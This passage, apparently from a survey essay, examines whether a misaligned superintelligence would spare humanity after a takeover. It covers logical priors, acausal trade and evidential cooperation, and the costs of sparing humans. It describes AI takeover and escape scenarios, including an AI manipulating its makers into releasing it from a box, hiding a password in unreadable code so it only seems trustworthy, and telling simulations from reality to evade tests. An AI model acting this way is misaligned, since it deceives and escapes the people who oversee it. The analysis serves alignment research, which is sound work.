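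Other commenters looked for reasons to pay that did not involve an impossible world. About half of all far-off digits are odd, so an agent that meets many such offers, each about a different digit, gains overall by always paying. A large enough universe might also contain games with the roles reversed, so a paperclip AI that gives up control here can expect staples AIs elsewhere to do the same. These reasons apply poorly to the difficulty of alignment, which is a single fact that is the same everywhere.

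An agent that pays also needs some assurance that Omega did not pick the digit because it was even. Otherwise, a predictor could look up the answers first and take $100 from the agent as often as it liked. Humans cannot rig the bet this way if they make their promise before they know how hard alignment is.

### An attempt to build one

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to construct a logical prior. The participants wanted an agent that pays when Omega asks, but still calculates the billionth digit of pi if someone offers it an ordinary bet on that digit. They treated a logical prior as a set of weights on theories that may contain contradictions the agent's makers have not yet found. One such theory is ordinary arithmetic plus the claim that the digit is even. Another adds the claim that it is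 odd instead, so one of the two must contain a contradiction.

In their first attempt, they built theories one axiom at a time and rejected an axiom only if it led to a contradiction within a short proof. The procedure could get stuck because sometimes an axiom and its negation both led to short contradictions. In their second attempt, they scored each theory by the share of consistency tests it passed, but two opposite conclusions could follow from the same assumption.

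The third attempt relied on the length of proofs. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so an agent can prove absurd things about an action it does not take. But such a proof usually has to simulate the whole agent first, so it is longer than a direct proof of what the action would bring. The agent therefore samples valid proofs at random within each theory, favouring short ones, and sees what they imply about each option. It then adds up the results according to the theories' weights.

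The agent also chooses which program to run rather than choosing an answer directly. For an ordinary bet, the best program calculates the digit and bets on the result, because it does well in both theories. For Omega's offer, the best program pays. The post reports that the method gives the desired behaviour if the prior is suitable, but the designers still have to supply the weights.

### Which weights, and from when

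*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) points out that when the bet is on a coin, the probability of one half comes from Omega's assurance that the coin is fair. The digits of pi are fixed, so when the bet is on them, the one half can only come from the agent's ignorance, which decreases as the agent thinks.

Dai asked how much an agent in the staples deal should pretend not to know. It could ask what it would have agreed to before it knew the millionth digit of pi, or before it knew that the first digit is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. The answer can determine whether it pays. Suppose an AI starts by giving the millionth digit a 50% chance of being odd, then finds a partial argument that lowers the chance to 0.5%, and finally finds a proof that the digit is even. If it fixed its probabilities at the start, it pays Omega. If it fixed them after the partial argument, it refuses,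 because 0.5% is below the 1% at which the bet breaks even. An AI trained on human writing learns arithmetic, physics and opinions about alignment together, so it is hard to say which moment in its history should count.

An updateless agent's choices also depend on the rest of its prior. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes an agent whose prior gave a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward anyone with a policy of updating on what they learn. If the lizards offer more than Omega does, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse Omega, even though it can see that there are no lizards. Demski argues that standard treatments avoid this problem by assuming that the agent's prior matches the problem as described. A realistic agent would need a broad prior to learn about the world at all, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds.

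Demski also doubts that designers would want an AI to be updateless about everything. If they had narrowed the choice to two priors, one of which would lead to catastrophe, they would want the AI to find out which was better and use it. They would then need a way to decide what the AI should update on, and he does not think anyone has settled that.

In another of his examples, Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100, always over the same coin toss or the same digit. On the usual assumptions, an updateless agent keeps paying forever, because it chose its policy once and nothing it learns later affects that choice. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. Sparing humans could be a commitment of this kind, because an AI that leaves them a planet gives up the planet's resources for as long as they survive.

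Another problem is that the agent must set aside one logical result, and whatever follows from it, while still using most of the logic it has learned. It needs arithmetic to compare $4,950 with nothing, and it needs to understand Omega's program to predict Omega's response. This may be manageable for a distant digit of pi, which has few consequences for anything else. But the difficulty of alignment is a fact about how minds work, and an AI would rely on it whenever it built or repaired a mind, so it would have to use the fact in its engineering while ignoring it when deciding what to do about humans.

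### What logical induction supplies

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) showed how an agent could assign sensible probabilities to logical claims, and gives the full account of the market in logical statements described earlier. A slow theorem prover supplies results one by one, and the algorithm sets prices so that claims the prover will eventually prove tend to become expensive well before the proof arrives. The paper lists 17 qualities people have wanted in such a reasoner. The algorithm has 12 of them, although its designers aimed directly at only two: that a computer can run it, and that no efficient trader can exploit it.

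A reasoner that uses logical induction trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones, which makes sense for an agent that wants to know the truth. The price of "the digit is odd" may start near 50 cents, but it goes to zero once the theorem prover shows that the digit is even. An agent that pays Omega has to keep acting on the 50 cents even though it agrees that zero is more accurate, and logical induction includes no rule for doing that.

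Someone who wanted a logical prior could use the prices from a particular day, but would still have to choose the day. Early prices are the least reliable. The algorithm's guarantees concern the long run, and its designers could give only poor bounds on how soon they take effect.

*Logical Induction* leaves other problems open. The algorithm has no way to direct its effort towards the claims that matter for a decision. It is also unclear how well it answers counterpossible questions, which are questions about what would follow if a logical truth were false. Mathematicians often answer these well. If someone asks what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, they may describe a kind of elliptic curve that would then have to exist, rather than reply that anything follows from a contradiction.

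### The gap in functional decision theory

To accept the logical version of Omega's offer, an agent has to consider what would happen if an even digit were odd. FDT requires a similar supposition even in cases involving twins, because the agent asks what would happen if its decision function gave a different output, and a fixed function's output is logically necessary.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an operation that would meet this need by taking any logical statement and returning the agent's probabilities if that statement were true. For example, it would give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They concede that it is not clear how to define this operation. Their formula instead requires the agent to already have a map of which facts, including facts of logic, depend on which others. The agent changes its own output on the map and follows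 the dependencies to see what else changes, much as existing methods trace the effects of a physical cause. They say that working out such a map from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. People can often tell when someone is predicting them, and can think about how their choices bear on the prediction. An FDT agent may only need to answer narrow questions of this kind.

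Schwarz (2018), a philosopher who had refereed the paper for a journal, was less confident. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he wrote that he knew of no good model for supposing something impossible. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows, including a contradiction. If FDT agents reasoned like that, supposing that they refuse to pay would imply both that they get the reward and that they don't. An agent that stayed certain of the axioms while supposing something that contradicts them would also break the laws of probability.

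Schwarz asked why an agent should not suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a given choice. Such agents are possible, so this is an ordinary supposition. It might replace the impossible supposition about the agent's own output, but it would not help with the digit, which is the same in every possible world.

Even a complete map would not make an FDT agent pay on a digit it has calculated. The agent's model includes probabilities for the results of calculations, and the agent should give nearly all the weight to an answer it has worked out. Yudkowsky and Soares provide no rule for disregarding such answers.

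### Whether uncertainty about logic lasts longer

As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, an AI can work out a digit of pi just by thinking. It has no way to observe a civilization so far away that its light never arrives. It could estimate how common such civilizations are from the history of life nearby, but could never check the estimate. Empirical facts about unreachable regions are therefore often better candidates than logical facts for something a superintelligence will remain unsure of.

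An AI that updates on everything it learns could therefore keep trading with partners who would reward it from regions it can never observe, as long as it thinks they are likely enough to exist. But it would stop honouring a bargain about a digit of pi once it had calculated the digit. An updateless AI might honour both bargains, but the logical one requires more of it, because no branch contains the reward and the AI must give weight to a world it knows is impossible. Soares later interpreted the logical coin as requiring the agent's behaviour to be independent of a fact.

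Under this policy, an AI values the bargain using its starting weights, whatever it later proves, so it keeps accepting only if those weights favored the bargain at the start. In Matolcsi's example, the other side offers the AI ten planets for one. Suppose the AI fixed its weights when it thought there was a 20% chance that alignment was easy enough for humans to succeed. It would value the deal at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 planets, even after proving that humans could never have succeeded. An AI that updated on that proof would value the deal at a loss of one planet. But if the AI had started at 5%, it would value the deal at 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1, a loss of 0.45 planets, and would refuse it permanently.

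## 2017 to 2023: cooperation with distant civilizations through correlated decisions

An AI could have a reason to help distant agents even if nobody simulates it and it has not worked out what any particular partner would do. If it thinks about such choices in the same way as many other agents, its own choice is evidence about theirs. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argued that agents who reason alike should therefore take each other's values into account, however far apart they are. Writers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. ECL relies on similar reasoning instead of the mutual simulation used in other versions of acausal trade.

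### From one choice to many

Oesterheld starts with a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a player who defects gets $5. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. As in the twins' dilemma, a CDT agent defects, while an EDT agent who expects the others to choose as she does cooperates.

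Cooperating can pay even if the players aren't near-copies. Suppose one player's cooperation makes each of the 19 others slightly more likely to cooperate. Cooperating costs the player $5 and brings in, on average, 19 × $2 times that increase in probability, so it pays if the increase is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a billion other players, an increase of three in a billion would be enough. Oesterheld thinks the universe probably contains so many agents that weak correlations suffice, even if 99.99% of them never consider the argument.

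Distant agents are in a similar game if they care about what happens in each other's regions. Suppose each can produce a benefit either for its own values or for each of k other cooperators, chosen at random. If all the correlated agents choose to help, each can expect to receive k benefits from the others. Helping is then better whenever k times the benefit to one recipient exceeds what the agent could have produced for its own values, which get no extra weight in the comparison.

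An agent can't avoid this correlation by making an exception for itself. Oesterheld imagines a player who adopts the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Players who reason like Dennis would put their own names in the rule, and everyone would defect. Similarly, if an AI accepts the general argument for cooperation but exempts its own planet, its choice is evidence that its trading partners will exempt their own stars.

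An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would not take part in this cooperation. If it expected someone to copy it tomorrow, it might commit today to cooperating with the copies, since it can still affect what they will be like. But distant civilizations are not copies of its future self, so such a commitment would not extend to them.

### What a compromise is worth

Oesterheld concludes that all the correlated agents should maximize the same weighted sum of their values. If each agent gave extra weight to its own values, they would miss some trades that benefit everyone. Suppose two agents can each either take 10 units or give the other 11. If each values its own units 1.2 times as much as the other's, both take the 10. If they weighted the units equally, both would give and each would receive 11.

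Suppose half of all civilizations want paperclips and half want flourishing evolved life. Each controls a region of 100 galaxies, and a goal's value in a region is the square root of the number of galaxies devoted to it there. If every civilization pursues only its own goal, each goal is worth 10 in half of the regions and nothing in the rest, an average of 5. If every civilization splits its galaxies evenly between the two goals, each goal is worth about 7.07 in every region, a gain of 41%.

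The gain shrinks if agents expect most others to share their values. The table gives the results of Treutlein's formulas for two equally placed value systems, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

| Share of others thought to hold the other values | Square-root returns: resources given away | Gain | Logarithmic returns: resources given away | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
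| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gain falls much faster than the share of partners does. When partners are rarer, an agent can expect less help, and each partner also gives less because it expects less in return. Armstrong called this a "double decrease" in 2017.

An AI that values paperclips in proportion to their number has neither kind of diminishing returns. It benefits only if payers can make enough paperclips to outweigh what it gives up. With one kind of payer, Treutlein's condition for such an AI to gain reduces to the earlier inequality, w × T > (1 − w) × c, where w is now the share of correlated agents who are payers. The loss c has weight 1 − w because all the other AIs that want paperclips spare their humans too. At the earlier rate of ten planets for one, w must again exceed one in eleven. Unlike the earlier w, this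 one does not fall to zero when the AI discovers that its world is unsimulated.

### When cooperation is stable

Treutlein models ECL as a game with many players in separate universes. Each player knows its own type, meaning its values and circumstances, and has beliefs about how common other types are. A player's payoff is the sum of what every player contributes to its values, so the model leaves out values such as wanting high average happiness across the multiverse.

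In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its action while the others' actions stay fixed, so here every player pursues its own values in its own universe. Treutlein therefore uses the dependency equilibrium, a concept introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a shared belief about how the players' actions are correlated. Under that belief, every action a player might take has the highest expected payoff available to that player, given what taking it implies about the others' actions.

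In one example, each player is equally likely to be either of two types. A player can produce 2 units for each type, or 3 for its own type and none for the other. With only one other player, universal cooperation gives each an expected 4 units and universal defection gives 4.5, so even perfectly correlated players defect. With ten others, cooperation gives 22 and defection 18. Cooperation is better once there are more than two others, because their contributions then outweigh what a player sacrifices in its own universe.

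Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Dependency equilibria therefore range from generous compromise to the Nash equilibrium itself, in which no one cooperates. If the players' actions are independent, however, the Nash equilibrium is the only one. Treutlein suggests that agents might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which in the simplest case maximizes the product of everyone's gains from the agreement.

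A compromise can also fail because some players do better without the rest. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players can each produce either 2.5 units for each of the two or 2 units for each of all three players. The third can produce 3 for itself, but only 0.5 for each of the others. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by leaving the third out. Cooperation can also harm outsiders. In a further example, two players raise their own payoffs from 5 to 8 and reduce a third player's from 15 to at most 5.

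### Whether the compromise would protect these humans

Humans who have lost control of their planet resemble the player that can offer little. In an invitation to comment on a draft of the 2017 paper, Oesterheld argued that a cooperator may still have reason to help those who can't help it. Its choice is evidence about what other agents will do for those who can't help them, and the cooperator may be one of those they help.

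A value's weight in the compromise also depends on how much support it has across the multiverse, and that support need not come from humans on Earth. Oesterheld suggests using biological and cultural evolution to estimate what distant cooperators want. Many of them may have evolved, and evolved beings plausibly care about creatures like themselves. If so, an AI following the compromise would give some weight to evolved life even where that life is powerless.

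But sparing the humans who already exist is only one way to do this. Oesterheld's example of benefiting other agents' values is creating a society whose members live happily, make art and do science. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Earth can support ten billion humans, or ten quadrillion simulated people if the AI turns it into computers. If the compromise gives each human and each simulated person equal weight, the AI can serve it a million times better by replacing the humans. And if distant civilizations only want beings like humans to exist somewhere, beings on other planets may already satisfy that wish.

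The humans on Earth are safer if distant civilizations object to killing people who already exist, since creating new people would not make up for those deaths. They are also safer if these civilizations value a general practice of AIs sparing their creators. These civilizations could not single out Earth in any case. In a 2017 series of posts, also called *Acausal Trade*, Armstrong points out that distant agents have only statistical knowledge of what exists elsewhere. An unusual agent can't tell them that it exists and that they should trade more with it. The same is true of an unusual species, so humans can't rely on being especially interesting or deserving.

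### Barriers to trade, and shared norms

In the simplest model in *Acausal Trade*, agents sit in separate rooms and never learn whether the others exist. Each can lower its own score to raise someone else's. Armstrong leaves aside any deal made before the agents know who they are. An AI that wants paperclips therefore has no obligation to make staples just because it might have wanted them instead. The bargains over digits of pi depended on obligations of that kind.

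He came to think that most of the difficulties were practical. Agents might want things that are hard to produce together, or disagree about what split is fair. Designers might also build AIs to refuse acausal trade. Any of these would shrink the network of partners, and the double decrease would then reduce what the remaining partners give. But the number of possible partners might be so large that much trade happens anyway.

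Alexander's 2018 version is more optimistic, in that superintelligences across the multiverse combine their values in one pact. Treutlein's examples give a reason to doubt this, because some members may do better by forming a smaller group without the others. The most powerful superintelligences could form a pact that excludes any that care about evolved life but have too little to offer.

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a different way for distant agents to reach agreement. If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end. Critch argues they can do better by writing out arguments or proofs about each other. One method he mentions uses a result in logic called Payor's lemma.

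Suppose each agent in a group follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that, if there is a proof that we all cooperate, then we all cooperate". If there were a proof that all cooperate, each agent could also prove the if-then statement in the rule, because its conclusion would already be proved. They would then all cooperate under the rule. This shows that the if-then statement is true, and the agents can prove it by the same argument, so they all cooperate. They don't have to simulate each other, but each has to know that the others follow the rule.

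Critch also thinks that bargaining with each partner separately is inefficient, and that an agent should instead work out what the whole population of trading civilizations would value and produce that. One reader replied that ECL seems to imply a single best compromise morality, in which an agent's own values count for very little because they are one sample among countless others. Such a morality would suit humans if it forbade AIs to destroy their makers, since the rule would cover humans without anyone having to know about Earth. The argument about proofs doesn't show that the morality would include this rule, because agents could use the same method to agree on almost any norm.

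### How learning can remove the correlation

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) updates on what it learns, so evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives it a reason to spare humans only while its choice is still evidence about what other agents will choose. That evidence depends largely on logical uncertainty, meaning that the agent does not yet know what its own reasoning and similar reasoning elsewhere will conclude.

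Oesterheld illustrates the problem with a variation on Hofstadter's game. A postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the players tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Like the twin who hears the other's move before choosing, you learn almost nothing about the others from your own choice, so you defect too. If every player hears such a prediction, they all defect and each get $5 instead of the $38 they would get if everyone cooperated.

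A superintelligence might make such predictions itself, by modelling how life evolves and what kinds of AI evolved life builds. Suppose that sparing humans takes 1 unit of resources, and that the AI would receive 1,000 units if all its trading partners cooperated. If its choice to spare humans raises the probability that each partner cooperates by 1 percentage point, the expected return is 10 units. If better models reduce that increase to 0.05 percentage points, the expected return falls to half a unit, and the AI would stop sparing humans even if partners were as common and as generous as before.

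Better self-knowledge could have the same effect. Oesterheld accepts that when an agent acts for a particular reason, its action gives it no evidence about agents who don't share that reason. If an AI traces its inclination to cooperate to a quirk of its training, its choice is evidence only about AIs with the same quirk. Those AIs may well have the same goals as it does, which leaves little to trade. If an AI can calculate what it will choose before it acts, acting gives it no evidence at all.

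Self-knowledge could also strengthen the correlation, if the AI finds that its choice follows from general reasoning that many kinds of agents share. Predicting the others may be harder than it looks, because their decisions depend on what they expect of agents like the AI. Treutlein notes that an agent can't neatly settle its beliefs about the others before choosing, since each side is trying to predict the other's choice. The AI may therefore never be in the position of the player who hears the postal worker's prediction. But this also makes it hard to say what the AI's choice is evidence of. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's report, gave this as one of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

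Oesterheld's own answer to the postal worker is updatelessness. An AI could commit to cooperating before it models the distant civilizations. Its decision would then depend on its prior, as in the bets on digits of pi, and it would spare humans only if the compromise looked worthwhile under that prior.

Treutlein leaves this problem out of the model by treating ECL as a single decision and assuming that agents don't revise the compromise when they learn more about their place in the universe. Treutlein considers this assumption plausible if agents can bind themselves to the compromise, or if they never learn enough to change their assessment. A superintelligence with billions of years to learn might well change its assessment, so humans would probably have to rely on the superintelligence having bound itself early.

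## 2022 and 2023: the case that no one would pay, and the reply that sparing humans is cheap

In 2022 Soares argued that an AI that reasons by functional decision theory (FDT) and wants paperclips will cooperate only when that gets it more paperclips. If humans build one by accident, and nobody's conduct depends on how it treats them, it has no reason to spare them. Soares thought people who know about FDT often miss this. Because FDT agents cooperate with their twins, some people expect an AI that reasons this way to be friendly in general, and to leave humanity a few stars or galaxies.

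### Paying only those who can tell

Soares starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers you two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. An FDT agent takes only the second box and usually gets $1 million. In Soares's variation, the predictor's little sister fills both boxes whatever she expects you to do, so the FDT agent takes both.

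An FDT agent also defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, unless enough of its other opponents care how it treats the rock. Suppose the payoffs are those of the twins' dilemma, 10% of opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with both them and a rock. Cooperating with everyone then brings $1,000,000 a game. Defecting against the rocks brings $1,001,000 from each rock but at most $1,000 from anyone else, for an average of at most $101,000. Soares doubts that the real universe contains many agents who care how rocks are treated. He also weights those agents by wealth, because the AI cares only about how many paperclips their goodwill is worth.

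Humans who build an AI they do not understand are much like the rock. Suppose they have a paperclip AI locked in a box and will release it in return for half of the reachable universe. Soares expects a superintelligence to manipulate them into opening the box, but he sets this aside to examine the bargain. The humans inspect the AI's code, understand some of it, and estimate a 50% chance that the AI will keep its word. They therefore expect to get a quarter of the universe on average, which is more than they expect from the next AI in line, so they open the box.

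The humans would also have released an AI that was going to cheat, because many treacherous AIs look exactly like this one to them. Cheating therefore doubles the number of paperclips without reducing the AI's chance of release. The AI would gain by honoring the deal only if the humans released it when it was going to do so and kept it locked up otherwise. They would have to judge this in advance, from the code of a mind that will be far more intelligent by the time it has to honor the deal.

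An AI that intended to reward humans for releasing it would want them to be able to see this. But an AI that only appeared trustworthy would do better, and the humans would have to tell the two apart. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind too obscure for humans to read, and cooperates only with agents who can find it. An alien superintelligence would find the password and could trade with the AI, while the humans would release it and get nothing in return.

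Soares thinks humans who could read a mind well enough to enforce the bargain could probably use that skill to solve most of the alignment problem, and so would not need to bargain. They could keep the paperclip AI on a disk unless it wrote the code for a second AI that would demonstrably devote 99.9% of the universe to human values and 0.1% to paperclips. They would also have to specify what they wanted done with their share. An AI that learned the word "good" from labelled examples might produce whatever its makers would label good, including bad things that look good to them.

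Competition between developers makes the humans' position worse. If a second laboratory is close behind with an AI that wants staples, the two AIs can bargain with each other. The humans demand half of the universe, but the staples AI might offer to use three quarters of it for paperclips if the first AI lets it escape instead.

### Eighty coin tosses

Humans could live well on much less than half of the universe. Soares puts one star system at about 10^-24 of the resources within reach. Let q be the probability that the humans would have kept the AI locked up if it had been going to refuse them a star system. Refusing saves the AI 10^-24 of its resources, but with probability q it never gets out and loses everything. The AI therefore does better to give them the star system if q is above 10^-24, and an AI that merely doubts the humans' insight would do so.

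Soares thinks that a superintelligence could push q below that figure. The probability of a fair coin landing heads 80 times in a row is about 10^-24, so the AI needs evidence as strong as 80 heads in a row. (He says about 75, which fits a slightly smaller universe.) An independent observation counts as one toss if it is twice as likely when the humans could not tell what the AI would do as when they could. An AI willing to spend a star's worth of resources on the question could scan the humans' brains and check whether anyone had looked at the part of its code that mattered. If nobody noticed the password, that alone might count as many tosses.

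One objection is that inspection must make humans more likely to launch a friendly AI than an unfriendly one, surely by more than 10^-24. Soares agrees that it probably does, but thinks this is the wrong comparison. He argues that the AI takes its code as given, so the relevant question is whether the humans' decision about that particular code depended on whether the AI would keep its side of the trade.

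His arithmetic assumes that the observations are independent. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI's method of studying humans was unsound, more observations by the same method could not reduce its doubt much below one in a billion. Such a flaw would help humans only if it had hidden a real ability to read the AI. But an AI deciding whether to give up 10^-24 of its resources has to consider errors it could otherwise ignore.

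### Simulators and threats

A simulator can watch what an AI does before deciding whether to reward it, so the reward depends on the AI's conduct, as Soares requires. Soares replies that a superintelligence will know when it is in the real world. He is arguing mainly against plans to train an AI in a series of increasingly realistic worlds so that it never knows whether it has reached the last one.

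He argues that the real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation the AI's makers could run. It is also the first world with a convincing explanation of how the AI came to exist, and the first in which the AI's hardware is made of the same stuff as everything around it. Simulators might not be able to fake a real stock market's response to a superintelligence's trades without simulating a great many human brains. Some problems, such as factoring very large numbers, are hard to solve but easy to check, so if the AI gets correct answers to them, somebody must really have a lot of computing power.

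Each of these tests detects only simulators with less computing power than the AI appears to have. A civilization with much more could supply the factors and simulate the brains. Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, accepts that humans cannot fool a superintelligence with present technology, but replies that we can't infer from this what simulations humanity's descendants could run after settling many galaxies.

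Soares also considers humans who ask the AI for half of the universe and promise to use some of it to simulate and reward cooperative copies of the AI. If the AI keeps everything, it has one universe's worth of paperclips. If it hands over half and the humans return 1% of the universe as a reward, it has 0.51 universes' worth. The humans cannot return more than they received, however many copies they run. Matolcsi agrees, and therefore proposes that humans ask for one planet and that the reward come from worlds where humans solved alignment.

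Other schemes rely on punishment. Humans facing an AI that cares only about its own reward signal might promise that, if they survive, they will run many copies of it and set the reward to zero for every copy that betrays them. Soares classes this as a threat because the humans would spend resources to make the AI worse off in order to change its behaviour. An agent known to give in to threats will receive more of them. In his example, an AI that gives in ends up in a universe with many threatened copies, whose average reward is 0.5. If it never gives in, nobody has a reason to make those copies, so it will very likely be the only one and get a reward of 1.

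The humans might insist that they would carry out the threat anyway. To influence the AI, they would have to recognize that it never gives in and still punish it at a loss to themselves, even though this achieves nothing. If they make the threat only because it might work, they have no reason to carry it out against an AI they know will refuse. Soares also expects that if an AI gave in to threateners who were stubborn enough, it would soon meet others who had damaged their own minds to become equally stubborn. He strongly suspects that FDT agents ignore all such threats, but does not prove it.

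If payers would make ten planets' worth of paperclips for an AI that spares humans, and do nothing to one that doesn't, an AI that refuses the offer is no worse off than it would have been without them. The argument about threats therefore does not apply to such payers. It applies better to Nelson's example of Alice, who would create a copy of AIXI and cut off its reward if it mistreated people. Matolcsi also rejects threats, partly on moral grounds, and wants every simulated AI to be glad to have been created.

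### Cheaper ways to do good

Soares replies differently to the suggestion that friendly agents elsewhere in the multiverse would compensate an AI for sparing humans. He argues that they would be buying human lives in the one place where an AI wants all the matter for something else, and that they would have to make paperclips in their own worlds with resources that could have supported happy lives there. If they want flourishing civilizations, creating them in their own worlds would take the fewest resources.

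The inequality from the first section shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that payers' worlds have a weight of 0.2, the AI's worlds have a weight of 0.8, and the AI must give up one planet to spare humans. The AI would then accept no fewer than four planets in return, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. At that minimum, the payers give up four planets in worlds with a weight of 0.2 and save one planet in worlds with a weight of 0.8, so their weighted loss and gain are both 0.8. A payer who values happy lives in proportion to their number, wherever they are, only breaks even. The payer loses if the AI asks for more than four planets or if arranging the trade uses up any resources of the payer's.

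The trade can still benefit whoever gives up resources to save humans if they care more about saving existing people than creating the same number of new ones, or if they have so many planets that a few more hardly matter. Soares grants that some aliens may be rich enough to make piles of paperclips in exchange for a few spared species. But he asks why they would choose humans over the many other causes they could support, including giant gold obelisks. He also thinks that worlds where humanity succeeded may have too little measure to offer much in trade.

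Soares would rather discuss the hope that aliens are kind without bringing in acausal trade. An AI might scan human brains before killing everyone and keep the scans in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. The aliens could pay on the spot and perhaps give the humans somewhere to live, but this would not keep anyone alive on Earth in the meantime. He finds such a sale easier to assess than a bargain with agents in another universe, because neither side has to predict the other from first principles.

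### What sparing humans would cost

In 2022 Soares wrote mostly about bargains for half of the universe, and he was least confident about bargains for very small shares. He conceded that a star system is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier still. He also conceded that he might be wrong in some way that would leave humans with a few kilograms of computing hardware to live on. In 2023 the debate turned to how small a share humans would need.

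In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) gave reasons why an AI with no interest in humans would kill them. It could burn the biosphere for energy, which by his recollection yields about ten times as much per square metre as a day of sunlight. It would also enclose the Sun or take it apart, and the Earth would freeze. Finally, humans who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival.

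Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should estimate how much the AI stands to gain. His own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He considered the energy from the biosphere negligible. He also argued that even a moderately advanced civilization could guard against humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with the humans' food.

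Christiano thought the main drawback of sparing humans, for an AI, was delay. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill people as a by-product. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay it by something closer to a month than a year. If a superintelligence develops much faster, a view he associated with Soares's institute, MIRI, he thought the delay would be more like hours or days.

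A delay matters because the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach. As the philosopher Toby Ord calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a civilization starting from Earth now could at most reach about 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Each year of waiting puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or about one part in 5 billion of the total. (With these star counts, one star system is worth 70 to 76 coin tosses, close to Soares's figure.)

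Three galaxies a year is thousands of stars every second. The AI would therefore lose no more by leaving the whole solar system to humans than by a delay of about a sixth of a millisecond. For an AI that values all resources equally, the planet itself matters only if sparing humans causes practically no delay. That could happen if the AI built its first factories elsewhere, such as on Mars, or had other reasons to wait. Matolcsi suggests that a sensible AI would want to be sure it could control its successors before sending them to other galaxies, and could leave the Earth alone while it worked this out.

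The AI could lose more by delaying if other civilizations are expanding towards us, because each year of waiting gives them territory it could have taken. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would be common enough to have reached the Earth already. He estimates the loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year. It could be about three times that, because a small percentage decrease in a sphere's radius reduces its volume by about three times that percentage. He thinks enough people want their friends and families to survive for humanity to offer one part in ten million of its resources.

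The table combines these estimates. The last column gives the lowest w (the weight of the payers' worlds) at which an AI would accept each offer if it values resources in proportion to their amount. It assumes that payers control as much as the AI does.

| What the AI gives up | Share of reachable resources | Lowest w at which it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight falling on the Earth | 5 × 10^-33 to 5 × 10^-31 | 5 × 10^-26 to 5 × 10^-24 |
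| The solar system | 10^-23 to 10^-21 | 10^-16 to 10^-14 |
| A day's delay | 5 × 10^-13 | 1 in 180,000 |
| A month's delay | 2 × 10^-11 | 1 in 6,000 |
| A year's delay | 2 × 10^-10 | 1 in 500 |
| A year's delay, with aliens expanding | 10^-8 | 1 in 11 |

Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to a delay of between two days and five years if no aliens are competing. Ryan Greenblatt reached similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He thinks keeping humans alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Keeping the Earth's environment intact would take the most resources, but probably still less than a billionth of what the AI has. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less. Scanning people's brains and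 running them as software would take the least, perhaps a trillionth.

An AI with only a very weak reason to spare humans might therefore choose the shelters or the scans. A trading partner who wanted people to go on living on Earth would have to make the reward depend on that and be able to tell whether the AI had let them.

These estimates assume the AI is patient. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would make it lose about 0.08% of what it wanted, roughly 50 million times as much as the galaxies lost in that month. An offer of one part in ten million could not make up for that. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would also care less about taking over, and might be more willing to make deals with humans.

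If several AIs were racing each other, they would also lose very little as a group by waiting a few days, but any one that waited alone might lose most of its share. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI might also have a slight reason to spare humans but never act on it. Greenblatt points out that people and organizations rarely pursue very minor goals unrelated to the rest of what they do, even when those goals would take very few resources.

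### A low price and a missing buyer

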